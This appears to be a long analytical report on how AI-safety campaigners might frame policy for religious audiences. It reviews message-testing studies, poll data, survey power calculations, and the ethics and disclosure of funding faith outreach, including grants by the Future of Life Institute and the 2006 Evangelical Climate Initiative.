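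In Lifeway's survey, 42 percent of churchgoers liked the idea of a sermon that applied biblical principles to AI, and 43 percent didn't. About half of those under 50 thought such a sermon would be worthwhile, but only a third of those over 65 did. Many pastors aren't ready to give one, since only about 12 percent told Barna that they felt equipped to guide their members on AI. A campaign that relies on sermons could therefore irritate nearly half the congregation before it brings up any policy.

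### Moral reframing

The theory behind most advice on religious messages comes from the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer. They noticed that people tend to argue from their own values even when trying to persuade somebody with different ones. In experiments published in 2015, they asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives. Only 9 percent appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly. When conservatives had to convince liberals that English should be the official language, 8 percent appealed to values that liberals hold more strongly.

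Moral reframing means arguing for the same policy by appealing to the listener's values. Conservatives became more favorable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more favorable to military spending after reading that the armed forces give poor people a fair chance. In an earlier experiment (2013), Feinberg and Willer presented pollution as contamination, with pictures of filth instead of damage, and conservatives' support for environmental protection rose.

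Restating the sample policy for Southern Baptists uses the same method, but the evidence for that method applies only loosely here. Feinberg and Willer matched broad values such as loyalty, purity and fairness to political camps. The Baptist argument for outside testing rests on a verse from Proverbs and the doctrine that sin can deceive even sincere developers, and an experiment about patriotism can't show whether that argument works. Southern Baptists can also judge whether the argument is sound by their own doctrine, while a conservative who reads that gay couples are patriotic has no doctrine to check that claim against.

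Later results are mixed. Jan Voelkel and Feinberg found in 2018 that reframed arguments could lower support for a presidential candidate among people on the candidate's own side. In 2023 Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer found that a candidate with left-wing economic policies did better when he spoke of family, country and tradition. But when Inkuk Kim, Matthew Hammond and Taciano Milfont ran a preregistered replication of a well-known experiment on reframed environmental messages in 2023, conservatives didn't respond as expected from the original study.

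The best-known field test is by Joshua Kalla, Adam Seth Levine and David Broockman (2022). Canvassers talked with voters about abortion, found out which values mattered to each one, and argued from those. Attitudes changed, and the change lasted. But a long conversation with an attentive stranger can persuade people for other reasons, so the appeal to values may not explain the whole effect. The method also suits a parish volunteer with an hour to talk better than a leaflet, because the volunteer can find out what a particular Catholic cares about instead of guessing from the denomination.

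The likely size of the effect matters as much as whether there is one. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team published a test of eleven short climate interventions, including one that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Even the most successful intervention, which had people write a letter to a child of the future, raised support for climate policy by less than 3 points on a 100-point scale. A new paragraph of scripture probably won't move a congregation by 10 points.

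### What the AI message tests did

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the largest set of experiments on AI messages in this group. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, except those in the control group, who read nothing. All participants then rated statements about AI and about policies to prevent harm, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

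All the messages were about bias, including one that compared AI to an amplifier that turns up whatever prejudice is already in the data. The results are relevant to cases like that of the woman whose housing claim the software refused, but they don't show how advocates should talk about loss of control. Some of the fieldwork took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when most people had never used a chatbot. The participants had volunteered for an online panel, and the institute set quotas for age, sex, race, income, education and party but not for religion. Because the control group read nothing, a difference between the groups could partly come from spending half a minute thinking about AI.

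A small FrameWorks pilot study with 250 people is more useful to religious writers. It tested five definitions of AI, and the two best made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient. One of these was that AI finds patterns in data but "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". A Catholic or Baptist text that denies that machines are conscious may therefore also help readers understand what machines do, although FrameWorks did not test religious doctrine.

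In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the message most likely to get people to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and surveyed 1,063 American adults on October 20 and 21, 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message a little over three times on average.

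Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which did consistently well however they were worded. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest people. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. A single line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real pulled down the mental health average, which shows how much one sentence can affect the score of a theme with only three.

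This method only ranks the messages, because people have to choose a most and a least compelling one even if they find all four persuasive or all four silly. There was no control group, so the test can't show that the jobs messages changed anyone's mind, or that the extinction messages didn't. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. Its focus groups also complicate the headline result, because people who cared deeply about losing their jobs rarely connected this to politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

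Engagious, an opinion research firm, used a third method, the dial test. Focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences win or lose their support. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

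In July the script warned that AI was making people dumber. It did poorly because AI users didn't think this was true of themselves, though they were more willing to believe it of children. In August the researchers changed the claim to "AI is dehumanizing", which did much better, slightly more so with liberals. This was the closest any of these tests came to an appeal to human dignity. A preacher might notice that the word has the advantage of being a criticism of the technology, not the listener.

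The July script also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the full story of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, and the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of it. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe, which had seemed like scaremongering in July, now seemed plausible.

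Engagious attributes the change to the attack, which is reasonable but unproven. The August script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, several other passages were new, and public worry may have grown in between. The firm doesn't say how many people took part, and a few dozen volunteers in about eight conversations would be too few to give precise numbers anyway.

### Where the results conflict

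Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is a poor theme for reaching the public, while Engagious's final script builds toward it, but both recommend starting with jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that extinction messages are weak because people have nothing in their experience to compare them with. The July attack supplied an example that didn't exist when they ran their test in 2025, so repeating the test with a message about the attack might produce a different ranking.

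The tests also measured different things, so a theme can rank last in people's preferences and still slightly change the views of those who hear it. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more dangerous.

The best evidence on whether an advocate's message should mention catastrophe comes from the first Engagious round. Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Three of the six resemble the sample policy: testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis. If that finding holds up, advocates can argue for testing and reporting without raising extinction. They probably do need to raise it to defend the clause against building AI that nobody can control, because a person who thinks loss of control is impossible has no reason to forbid it. A kill switch is also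 easier to support than a ban.

Conservatives in the dial tests were warmer toward specific measures than toward "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. A liberal woman had a similar worry and asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" This matters for religious writers, whose texts tend to call for regulation without naming specific measures. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that narrow campaigns also carry a risk, since a campaign on children may produce only an age limit for chatbots.

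### Religious messengers

Conservatives' indifference to warnings from three technology executives suggests that the messenger matters. A pope or a pastor might be more persuasive, but the evidence on religious messengers comes from other issues and is less encouraging than many campaigners assume.

Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, his encyclical on the environment, in June 2015. Nan Li and colleagues compared telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, including more than 700 Catholics, from just before and just after its release. Overall, people who had heard of the encyclical weren't more concerned about climate change than people who hadn't. Awareness of it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives, and conservative Catholics who knew of it tended to give the pope less credibility on the subject. They seem to have settled the conflict between their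 church and their party by trusting the pope less.

Other researchers found more of an effect. A team from Yale and George Mason University reported that 35 percent of American Catholics said the pope had influenced their views on global warming, although people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues ran an experiment in which some participants saw a photograph of Francis before answering questions, and those participants were somewhat more likely to treat climate change as a moral issue. The photograph experiment has the better design because it randomly assigned who saw the photograph. In Li's interviews, the people who had heard of the encyclical probably followed politics closely, and such people already disagree more about climate. But Li's study has the advantage of measuring a real encyclical, with the news coverage and political argument that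 came with it.

Starting in 2012, the Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition of evangelical pastors and organizations, ran advertisements that used scripture to argue for immigration reform. The political scientist Michele Margolis found in 2018 that evangelicals who encountered the group's message became more supportive of reform. Even so, the House never voted on the reform bill that the Senate passed in 2013, and in 2016 about eight in ten white evangelical voters chose Donald Trump, who had promised a border wall.

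A field experiment by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) may be the most hopeful precedent. For a month, they showed online videos about climate change to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist who is an evangelical. Republicans there became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is real, caused by people and harmful. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of Hayhoe's faith from that of the general's military background, but all of the speakers belonged to groups the audience already trusted.

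Pope Leo starts with a good deal of trust, but also some of the same problems as Francis. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026), 78 percent of Catholics viewed him favorably, down from 84 percent a year before. He had clashed publicly with President Trump over the war in Iran that April, and 19 percent of Catholics told Pew he had been too critical of the administration. If AI policy comes to look like another quarrel between them, conservative Catholics may treat Leo's warnings as they treated Francis's. That hadn't happened by October 2026, when, according to AP, about half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast.

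### Whether anyone has tested religious framing of AI risk

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether religious or moral framings change minds about AI policy. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) comes closest. It reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Respondents saw five quotations about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty percent of voters agreed with the most popular one, Pope Leo's statement that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" and develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life.

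| Speaker, hidden from participants | What the quotation argued | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60 percent |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44 percent |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38 percent |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35 percent |
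| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32 percent |

Leo's quotation came first without his name attached, so the survey doesn't measure his effect as a messenger. It doesn't isolate the effect of religious language either, because the quotation doesn't mention God and the five speakers argued for different things. Almost anyone can agree that engineers should have moral discernment, even people who oppose every clause of the sample policy. Andreessen's quotation also appealed to morality but came last, so a moral tone by itself doesn't win people over.

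A poll by The Economist and YouGov, taken days after the encyclical came out in May 2026, has a similar limit. Scanlon reports in *Poll* that 61 percent of Americans agreed with Leo that AI can do good if it protects human dignity, and 83 percent agreed with his statement that AI systems don't feel joy or pain. She doesn't say whether the questions named him, and nobody tested a version from a secular speaker for comparison. The 83 percent can't be counted as people he persuaded, since most people probably believed the statement before he wrote it.

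Toscano and Stone provide stronger evidence on liability. About 80 percent of their respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Seventy percent supported major fines for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent for one whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. The sample policy's liability clause therefore starts with high support for both familiar harms and rogue AI, so a religious version can change relatively few minds.

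### A design for the sample policy

To learn whether the Southern Baptist version of the sample policy persuades Southern Baptists, a coalition could randomly divide a sample of them into three groups. All three would read the policy's four clauses. One group would read nothing else, the second would also read ordinary secular reasons for the clauses, and the third would also read the Baptist reasons about sin, confession and dominion. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the religious reasons persuade people more than the secular ones do. Without the secular group, the coalition could mistake the effect of hearing any reason for the effect of the religious reasons.

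The number of people depends on how small an effect the coalition wants to be able to detect. Suppose 60 percent would support the policy after reading the secular reasons and 65 percent after reading the Baptist ones. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level), and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is (the power). For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

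n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.65, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. The result is about 1,470 people per message. If the coalition surveys a general sample and only a fifth of it belongs to the target group, it needs about 7,350 people per message.

| Support rises from 60 percent to | People in the target group, per message | People in a general sample, if a fifth are in the target group |
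|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 360 | 1,800 |
| 65 percent | 1,470 | 7,350 |
| 62.5 percent | 5,960 | 29,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With three groups, the middle row requires 4,410 Southern Baptists, or about 22,000 Americans if the coalition can't find Baptists directly. The climate experiments suggest the bottom row may be more realistic.

Existing surveys aren't large enough to cut this cost much. Pew's 2026 sample of 9,750 adults included 1,848 Catholics, about 19%. The margin of error for Catholics is 3.2 points, wider than for a simple random sample of that size, because Pew has to weight some answers more heavily than others. The results are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 940 Catholics. An experiment that split Pew's Catholics between two messages could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or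 more.

Testing whether religious wording persuades believers more than other people takes an even larger sample. Researchers have to compare two differences, so they need about twice as many people in each of four groups. Testing many messages also raises the risk of a false positive. If ten messages all have no effect, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one appears to work at the 5 percent level. The coalition should write down in advance which comparison counts, then repeat the test on new people before printing anything.

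The messenger needs a separate test. A secular and a religious version of the message could each appear with no name, a pastor's name or a computer scientist's name. That makes six groups, and detecting a 5-point effect would take nearly 9,000 Baptists. A coalition with less money should test the messenger and the wording one at a time, because a study that is too small will probably miss a real effect and lead people to conclude that faith outreach is useless.

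Surveys also can't reproduce a sermon. To test one, researchers would have to assign whole churches at random, since everyone at a service hears the same sermon. Members of one church tend to think alike, so each additional member adds less information. If 50 people per church answer, and 5 percent of the variation in their views lies between churches, the sample has to be about three and a half times as large as it would be if people were assigned individually, or roughly 100 churches for each version of the sermon.

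The coalition's questions matter as much as its sample size. It should ask about each clause separately, because support for incident reports could hide opposition to the red line. Participants should also hear opposing arguments. Engagious found that its optimistic script about cures and food persuaded few people, but the China argument worried conservatives. A Baptist who supports the policy after reading one paragraph may change their mind after hearing that argument. The researchers should ask again a month later. If a third of the participants have dropped out by then, each group needs to start with about 2,200 people.

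The sample should include people outside the intended tradition, since a message written for Baptists will reach Catholics and atheists too. If it raises support by 3 points among Baptists and lowers it by 3 among everyone else, and Baptists are a fifth of the audience, overall support falls by almost 2 points.

A single congregation can run a much cheaper test. FrameWorks held short interviews with 50 people before it ran any experiments. A pastor could read the text to a dozen members and ask each to explain the fourth clause in their own words. These interviews can't show whether support would rise, but they will quickly reveal whether members mistakenly think they are voting to ban chatbots.

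## Funding and organising faith outreach without using the communities

Campaigners can find a message that persuades Southern Baptists and still treat them badly. They instrumentalise a community when they use it for an end that it hasn't examined and adopted for itself. Allies always use each other to some extent, and it isn't wrong for a campaign to gain a bishop's endorsement while the diocese gains a speaker who can explain AI. Kant's rule forbids treating people *merely* as means, so the members need a real chance to think the policy over and refuse it.

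A congregation that receives an offer of money, a speaker or a place on a list of signatories can ask five questions:

1. Who set the agenda? If a mosque asks for help with teenagers and chatbots and ends up hosting an evening on superintelligence, it has taken on somebody else's priorities.
2. Who pays, and who knows about it? A board may know while the people in the pews don't.
3. Could the group reach the opposite conclusion and keep the support?
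4. Does the advocate believe what he is saying? An atheist can honestly tell Baptists that their doctrine of sin supports outside testing, if he admits he is an atheist and thinks the inference is sound.
5. What does the community keep afterward? It might keep trained leaders and a study guide, or only its name on an old letter.

Funders will find it hardest to fake support for independent study when a group reaches the opposite conclusion from theirs. Suppose a foundation offers a Baptist association $100,000 over two years to study the sample policy. The members approve outside testing, incident reports and liability, but vote down the clause against building AI that nobody can control, because they agree with Joseph Hutchinson that America shouldn't slow down. Whether the foundation still pays the second year's money shows whether it was funding study or agreement. Outsiders can't tell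 which until a group disagrees, so it is worth asking a funder to name one that did.

### The Future of Life Institute's religious grants

The best documented case is a grant program run by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the call to prohibit superintelligence. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered $30,000 to $300,000 per project and up to $1.5 million in all. Applications closed in February 2026, and the institute has since listed 16 projects. Eleven are Christian, including one Latter-day Saint project, two are Muslim, one is jointly Christian and Muslim, one is Hindu and one is Reform Jewish. A network of about 350 churches will establish red lines for AI, Wheaton College will write a curriculum for pastors on the dangers of "social AI", and Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will produce a declaration. The institute's list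 doesn't include grant amounts, but if it spent the full sum, the average grant would be about $94,000.

The institute set a good part of the agenda. In its call for proposals, it refers to "the fight for a positive AI future" and wants religious leaders to draw red lines, above all against uncontrollable systems. Applicants had to propose red lines, but each group could choose its own. A group could therefore draw its line at autonomous weapons and ignore superintelligence, but a group that saw no need for any line didn't fit the program. The institute offered applicants the evangelical letter to President Trump and the Fraternity appeal to Pope Leo as models, and both reject machines that nobody can control.

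The suggested topics are much wider than that, including work, religious liberty, loneliness and polls of what believers think. Wheaton's project has little to do with superintelligence. Other winners seem to have reached their conclusions before applying. New Polity, a Catholic media organization, will hold an event in Washington to "unite Catholics opposed to inhuman powerful AI". The funder need not have pressured New Polity, since it can choose applicants who already agree with it. The effect on Catholics as a whole is harder to dismiss, because those who worry about AI get a funded event in the capital while those who think delaying AI will lead to deaths have to pay for their own.

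Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying, as US law defines it, or on supporting candidates. Roughly, that definition covers only attempts to sway legislators on particular legislation, directly or by urging the public to contact them. The money can therefore still fund other political work, such as a sermon on why machines must not rule people or a declaration of red lines in general terms.

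The payment terms are the weakest point. Even when the institute approves a project for several years, it formally awards and pays for only the first, and later payments are at its discretion and depend on "satisfactory progress". That could mean only that the workshops took place, or it could mean that the institute liked the red lines, and a grantee who isn't sure which will be tempted to choose ones it will like. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes a promise, for a journalism project, that the institute does not exercise editorial control over the reporting. The entry for Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint initiative whose 2025 meeting Elder Gong addressed, has no such sentence. The grant agreement may well contain one, and if so, the institute could easily publish it. The Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) does give the amount of the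 grant, $174,000.

The Future of Life Institute also funds work outside religious programs. It gave a think tank $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to its *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). The same think tank published the survey in which Pope Leo's unsigned quotation beat Sam Altman's. The institute's description of the grant doesn't mention that survey, and the grant doesn't make the survey's numbers wrong, but anyone who cites them to a legislator should mention the grant.

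### The charge of laundering, and the replies

Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* makes the harshest version of the criticism, accusing groups linked to effective altruism of paying clergy to promote a regulatory agenda. It argues that these groups don't share the clergy's values but hope to use the clergy's moral credibility to "launder their agenda through the pulpit". It adds that they change the theological packaging for each audience while the agenda stays the same.

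Some of this is accurate. *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, a notice on an effective altruism website, advertised the institute's grants under the heading "Building effective altruism", among others. The website's editors may have chosen that heading, but a pastor who saw it could reasonably wonder whether he would be helping to build that movement. It is also true that translation changes the reasons for a policy while keeping the policy itself. This becomes dishonest when the advocate hides who is doing it or offers reasons he thinks are bad.

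Other parts of the article go too far. Dossier says communities get the money as long as they adopt an unpopular "AI Doomer agenda". The institute's terms don't require that, and most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Dossier also treats Gong's remark that "we still need effective altruism" as praise for the movement, but in his next sentence he asks for caution about unintended consequences. He may only have meant altruism that works.

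Defenders can also point to pastors with no visible connection to any grant. Hutchinson says in Mint's *AI has a god problem* that his sermon on AI grew out of questions from his congregation. The National Association of Evangelicals had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws months before its president joined 42 other faith leaders in a November 2025 letter on the same subject. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* publicized that letter for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that also keeps the text on its website. The Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025), which led the effort, signed as a group of organizations with long records on other issues, so a campaign group probably didn't have to persuade them to sign, though it may have chosen the timing.

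The evangelical letter to Trump is the best public evidence on whether a group can disagree with the institute and keep its support. The institute publicized the letter even though the signatories opposed a slowdown, and Johnnie Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. But the signatories agreed with the institute about uncontrollable machines, so the letter doesn't show how the institute would treat a group that disagreed about those.

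Critics of the grants should also consider spending on the other side. Leading the Future, a pro-AI-industry network of political committees, has received more than $140 million, over 90 times the religious program's funding cap. Its advertisements reach churchgoers among other voters, though clergy aren't its main audience.

### The Gospel Coalition

On September 16, 2026, the evangelical news organization WORLD published *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit*. The Gospel Coalition is a network of evangelical pastors with a widely read website. According to the institute that made the grant, the network will use the money to discuss the theologically sound use of AI on its podcast "Silicon Spiritualities", at a retreat for fellows, at its women's conference and in training for ministry leaders. "Anti-AI" fairly describes the funder's view of superintelligence, but it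 is a hostile label for an organization that says it wants AI to be a tool for everyone.

The agenda appears to be The Gospel Coalition's own. *Give to TGC's AI Initiative* asks ordinary donors to support the podcast, a book of essays and an online study group. In another appeal, the coalition sought $350,000 for a benchmark of whether chatbots give "heretical answers" about the gospel, Jesus and ethics, although heresy is not on the institute's long list of suggested topics.

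Whether the coalition disclosed the grant adequately is a closer call. The institute's list of winners names the coalition, so the grant was public, but the word "confirms" suggests that a reporter asked about it before the coalition had publicized it much. A donor who gives $50 to the podcast has an interest in knowing that a campaign group is also funding it. The simplest fix is a sentence disclosing this at the start of each episode.

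### A pastors' coalition

The Alliance for Secure AI is a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI and recruits pastors through its own coalition. Its *Virtual Convening* invited faith leaders to a first online meeting, and 59 people signed up. It promised to explain why faith voices are essential, what is "already underway across the AI safety community" and how their congregations could engage. The planned agenda was mostly a briefing by the campaign, which is a normal way to begin, but an invitation asking the pastors what worried them would have been a better start.

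A draft web page for the Alliance for Secure AI's coalition, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, offers pastors an eight-week study and a handbook with sermon starters and a benediction. Members have no duty to raise money, endorse anyone or speak in public. The draft describes the coalition as being about human dignity, "not a policy alignment", but also includes the line "Pulpits reach where policy can't". The page still has a placeholder for a newspaper quotation, so the final wording may differ, and the Alliance should get credit for any improvement.

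There is little reason to doubt the organizers' sincerity. Randan Steinhauser, who leads the faith coalition, and her husband Brendan, the Alliance's chief executive, are active Catholics who have worked on Republican campaigns for years. In Shapira's interview *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Randan based her case on the belief that people are made in God's image and asked whether those who want to honor God have a moral obligation to fight for humanity. Brendan listed "traditional lobbying" among the Alliance's methods. Shapira reports that they believe building coalitions now will lead to regulation of superintelligence.

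This means a pastor's name could be used to support policies he didn't agree to when he joined. The coalition can truthfully take no position on any bill while its convener lobbies for several. A senator's aide who sees 200 pastors on a list "for Secure AI" will assume that they want whatever the lobbyist with the list wants. The draft promises that members can "unsubscribe any time", which stops the emails. A pastor should ask whether unsubscribing also removes his name from the list, and whether the Alliance will get his permission before showing his name to anyone in Congress.

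### Curricula for churches and mosques

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and the nonprofit AI and Faith have written free courses for evangelical churches and for mosques. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) lists its grant for the work as $242,981. The Institute for Security and Technology named the funder in the headline of its announcement, *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The funder also appears in a list of common questions in the finished courses, released in November 2026.

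The two organizations had the money and the plan before congregations became involved. The grant came in July 2025 and the announcement in October. Thirteen experts joined in March 2026 to give strategic guidance, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026). Churches and mosques then tested the material, and their feedback helped set the recommended length of each session, which is longer for Muslims than for Christians. Scholars of both faiths also worked on the courses, so the theology didn't come from the funder.

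These courses leave more room for disagreement than the grants program does, since nobody has to produce a red line. According to AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, groups decide in the last of five units how to apply what they have learned, and individual members "may (and likely will!)" differ. The congregation also keeps everything, including a handbook and a discussion leader's guide. The main doubt is about the next step, engaging "at the public and policy level". The original announcement mentioned channeling these voices into policy conversations. Someone like Rabbi Gil Student, who thinks AI policy lies outside a rabbi's expertise, could finish the course still holding that view and find no next step written for him. One page on good reasons to stay out of policy would fix that.

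*Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes the atmosphere at a gathering on *Magnifica Humanitas* that the funder's religion team convened in Washington in June. Vish belongs to a local church and Khan to a Muslim community. They report that participants didn't all agree and discussed how people outside the Catholic Church might respectfully contest the encyclical's assumptions. They also criticise its idea of "digital sobriety" for treating AI use as a personal choice when the problem also calls for national and global policy. Vish and Khan work for a grantee, so their praise of the event counts for less than their criticism. Still, the criticism favours a focus on policy, which the funder also wants from religious groups.

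### The Antichrist website

Bad faith is easiest to recognize when someone explains the plan in public, as one man did on a forum for effective altruists. He had grown up Christian and become agnostic, and he described a quick way to get Christians behind AI regulation. The Book of Revelation, as he remembered it, predicts a false Christ, so he had built a chatbot that met the criteria for one and put it online. He hoped the Vatican would warn its priests about AI, and he wanted Christian readers to pass the link to their pastors.

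He failed two of the five tests. He didn't believe that AI was the Antichrist, and the Christians he hoped to frighten would never have seen the planning. The policy he wanted may have been sensible, but the plan was manipulative because it would have worked only on people who didn't know about it.

Christians on the same forum corrected him. One, raised evangelical and now Catholic, said that hearing about AI risk this way would have made them less likely to take it seriously. They also objected to manipulating religious beliefs "we don't share in directions that are personally convenient for us", and thought the most thoughtful believers would notice. Another pointed out that Christians who study the end times expect a very personal Satan and would see a killer AI as a soulless force, more like a meteor. The man thanked them and said he would seriously consider giving up the approach.

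The correction took him only an afternoon because he had asked before spending any money. Campaigns can deliberately do the same by showing their plan, including what they hope to gain, to a few believers who owe them nothing. If the organizers would be embarrassed to have the congregation read their strategy memo, they should change the strategy.

### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

Evangelicals have been through a very similar dispute. In February 2006, 86 prominent leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, a Bible-based call for action on global warming. Two weeks earlier, the Hewlett Foundation, a large secular philanthropy, had awarded $475,000 for it through a religious environmental partnership (Hewlett Foundation, *National Religious Partnership for the Environment*, 2006). The campaign bought television and radio spots, and its supporters had breakfast with Senator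 Joe Lieberman on launch day.

Hewlett also gave generously to Planned Parenthood. Baptist Press reported that Concerned Women for America and Operation Rescue, which both oppose abortion, attacked the initiative for taking Hewlett's money. The popular evangelical blogger Challies called the discovery "surprising and disturbing" in *The Funding Behind The Evangelical Climate Initiative*. By September the Acton Institute (2006), which favors free markets, was asking why "a pro-abortion foundation" would want to fund evangelicals, and promoting a paper titled *From Climate Control to Population Control*.

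Yet the organizers had been open about the funding. Christianity Today reported that Jim Ball, who spoke for the campaign, had named Hewlett and two other foundations at the launch press conference. Ball was also sincere. He had run a campaign called "What Would Jesus Drive" in 2002, and Kovaleski quotes *Time* magazine's judgment that he came to his environmental beliefs "honestly: through Scripture". The initiative did well on agenda, disclosure and sincerity, but the money still damaged it, because opponents only had to tell pro-life Christians what else Hewlett funded, not prove that it had dictated anything.

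A congregation should therefore look up a funder's other grants before accepting its money. It should also expect the funding to become the focus of attention, because people who dislike a policy find it much easier to attack a donor than to argue against the policy. In 2006, some of these critics disliked both the donor and the policy.

The initiative's deeper problem may have been its lack of grassroots support. Teles and Bean, in a study for the think tank New America that Hewlett also funded, describe how environmentalists drew evangelicals into a climate campaign and then discovered the limits of convening leaders. Eighty-six signatures did not give the initiative a following. Interfaith statements on AI carry the same risk, since a denomination's president can sign long before its members have discussed the subject.

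Funding can also influence a group without anyone giving orders. In a later grant to the same partnership, the Hewlett Foundation paid first for six months of planning and released the rest only when the planning was complete. It noted that this would be the first time in 20 years that the partners had agreed on common climate goals. They may have been glad to agree, but they also stood to receive the rest of the grant when they did. In ChurchLeaders' *Christianity Today Nixes Buyout Offer From Canon Press*, Hayden Ludwig, a conservative critic of Hewlett's more recent grants to the magazine Christianity Today, said that a publication becomes dependent on outside money and gradually reorients itself to keep the money coming. He was warning about the left, but the warning applies equally to a ministry that takes money from a technology company.

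### Safeguards and what they cost

Every safeguard costs somebody something, usually the funder or the campaign.

| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| The funder gives up any say over conclusions, in writing | It may pay for a statement against its own policy |
| The funder pays everything at the start, or renews on work done and not on positions taken | It loses some protection against badly run projects |
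| The group names the funder and the amount in every course, talk and statement | Critics get a headline |
| Members hear an opponent of the policy before they vote | Decisions take longer, and fewer are unanimous |
| Signatures lapse after a year unless people renew them | The list gets shorter, and somebody has to send the reminders |
| The community spends a share of the grant on a need it chose | The campaign gets less for its money |

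The first two matter most, because they answer the question about opposite conclusions before anyone has to test it. A grant agreement could say:

> The funder may not review, change or delay anything the congregation publishes. The congregation may decide that the policy is wrong and say so in public, and this will not affect any payment.

A funder that believes its case is good should be able to sign this, because most groups that study the matter will presumably agree with at least part of its case. A refusal suggests to the congregation that the funder lacks that confidence.

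The Southern Baptists' ERLC offers the best model for disclosure. It has published what it received for its work on technology, when, and for what purpose. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favors light regulation, gave $24,000 in 2019 for the meetings and launch behind the evangelical statement on AI, and the grant also helped get the statement to members of Congress. Facebook gave $50,000 in 2020, which went to research on speech and religious freedom online. The ERLC also explained how it would spend the balance. With these facts, readers can ask whether a statement that tells Christians not to fear the future would have been different without Koch money, though it probably would not have been. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute sees "some aspect of PR" in AI companies' meetings with clergy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders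 to seek ethical advice*, and the institute should expect the same suspicion.

Disclosure should also cover whoever organizes the meeting. Readers of Kim's newspaper column learned that the American Security Foundation had convened the Rome summit, but few of them will have known who funds the foundation. Its *Organization Overviews* includes a request for $2.25 million over three years for a hub to build a broad coalition and "professionalize narratives" on AI safety. The "Disclosure" entry beside the amount is "To Be Decided". That may refer to something harmless, but a religious leader could ask what it means before lending his name.

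Another option is a funder with no stake in AI policy. The Lilly Endowment, which has supported American religious life for decades, gave the University of Notre Dame $50.8 million for a Christian network on the ethics of AI. That is more than 30 times the ceiling of the Future of Life Institute's religious program. Meghan Sullivan, who directs the network, said in Angelus News' *Notre Dame's $50M grant aims to bring faith-based ethics to AI future* that it is "not directly focused on changing technology policy" and wants to form "the souls of users". Few people could accuse the network of having a regulatory agenda, but a parish that wanted help deciding whether to support the sample policy would have to look elsewhere.

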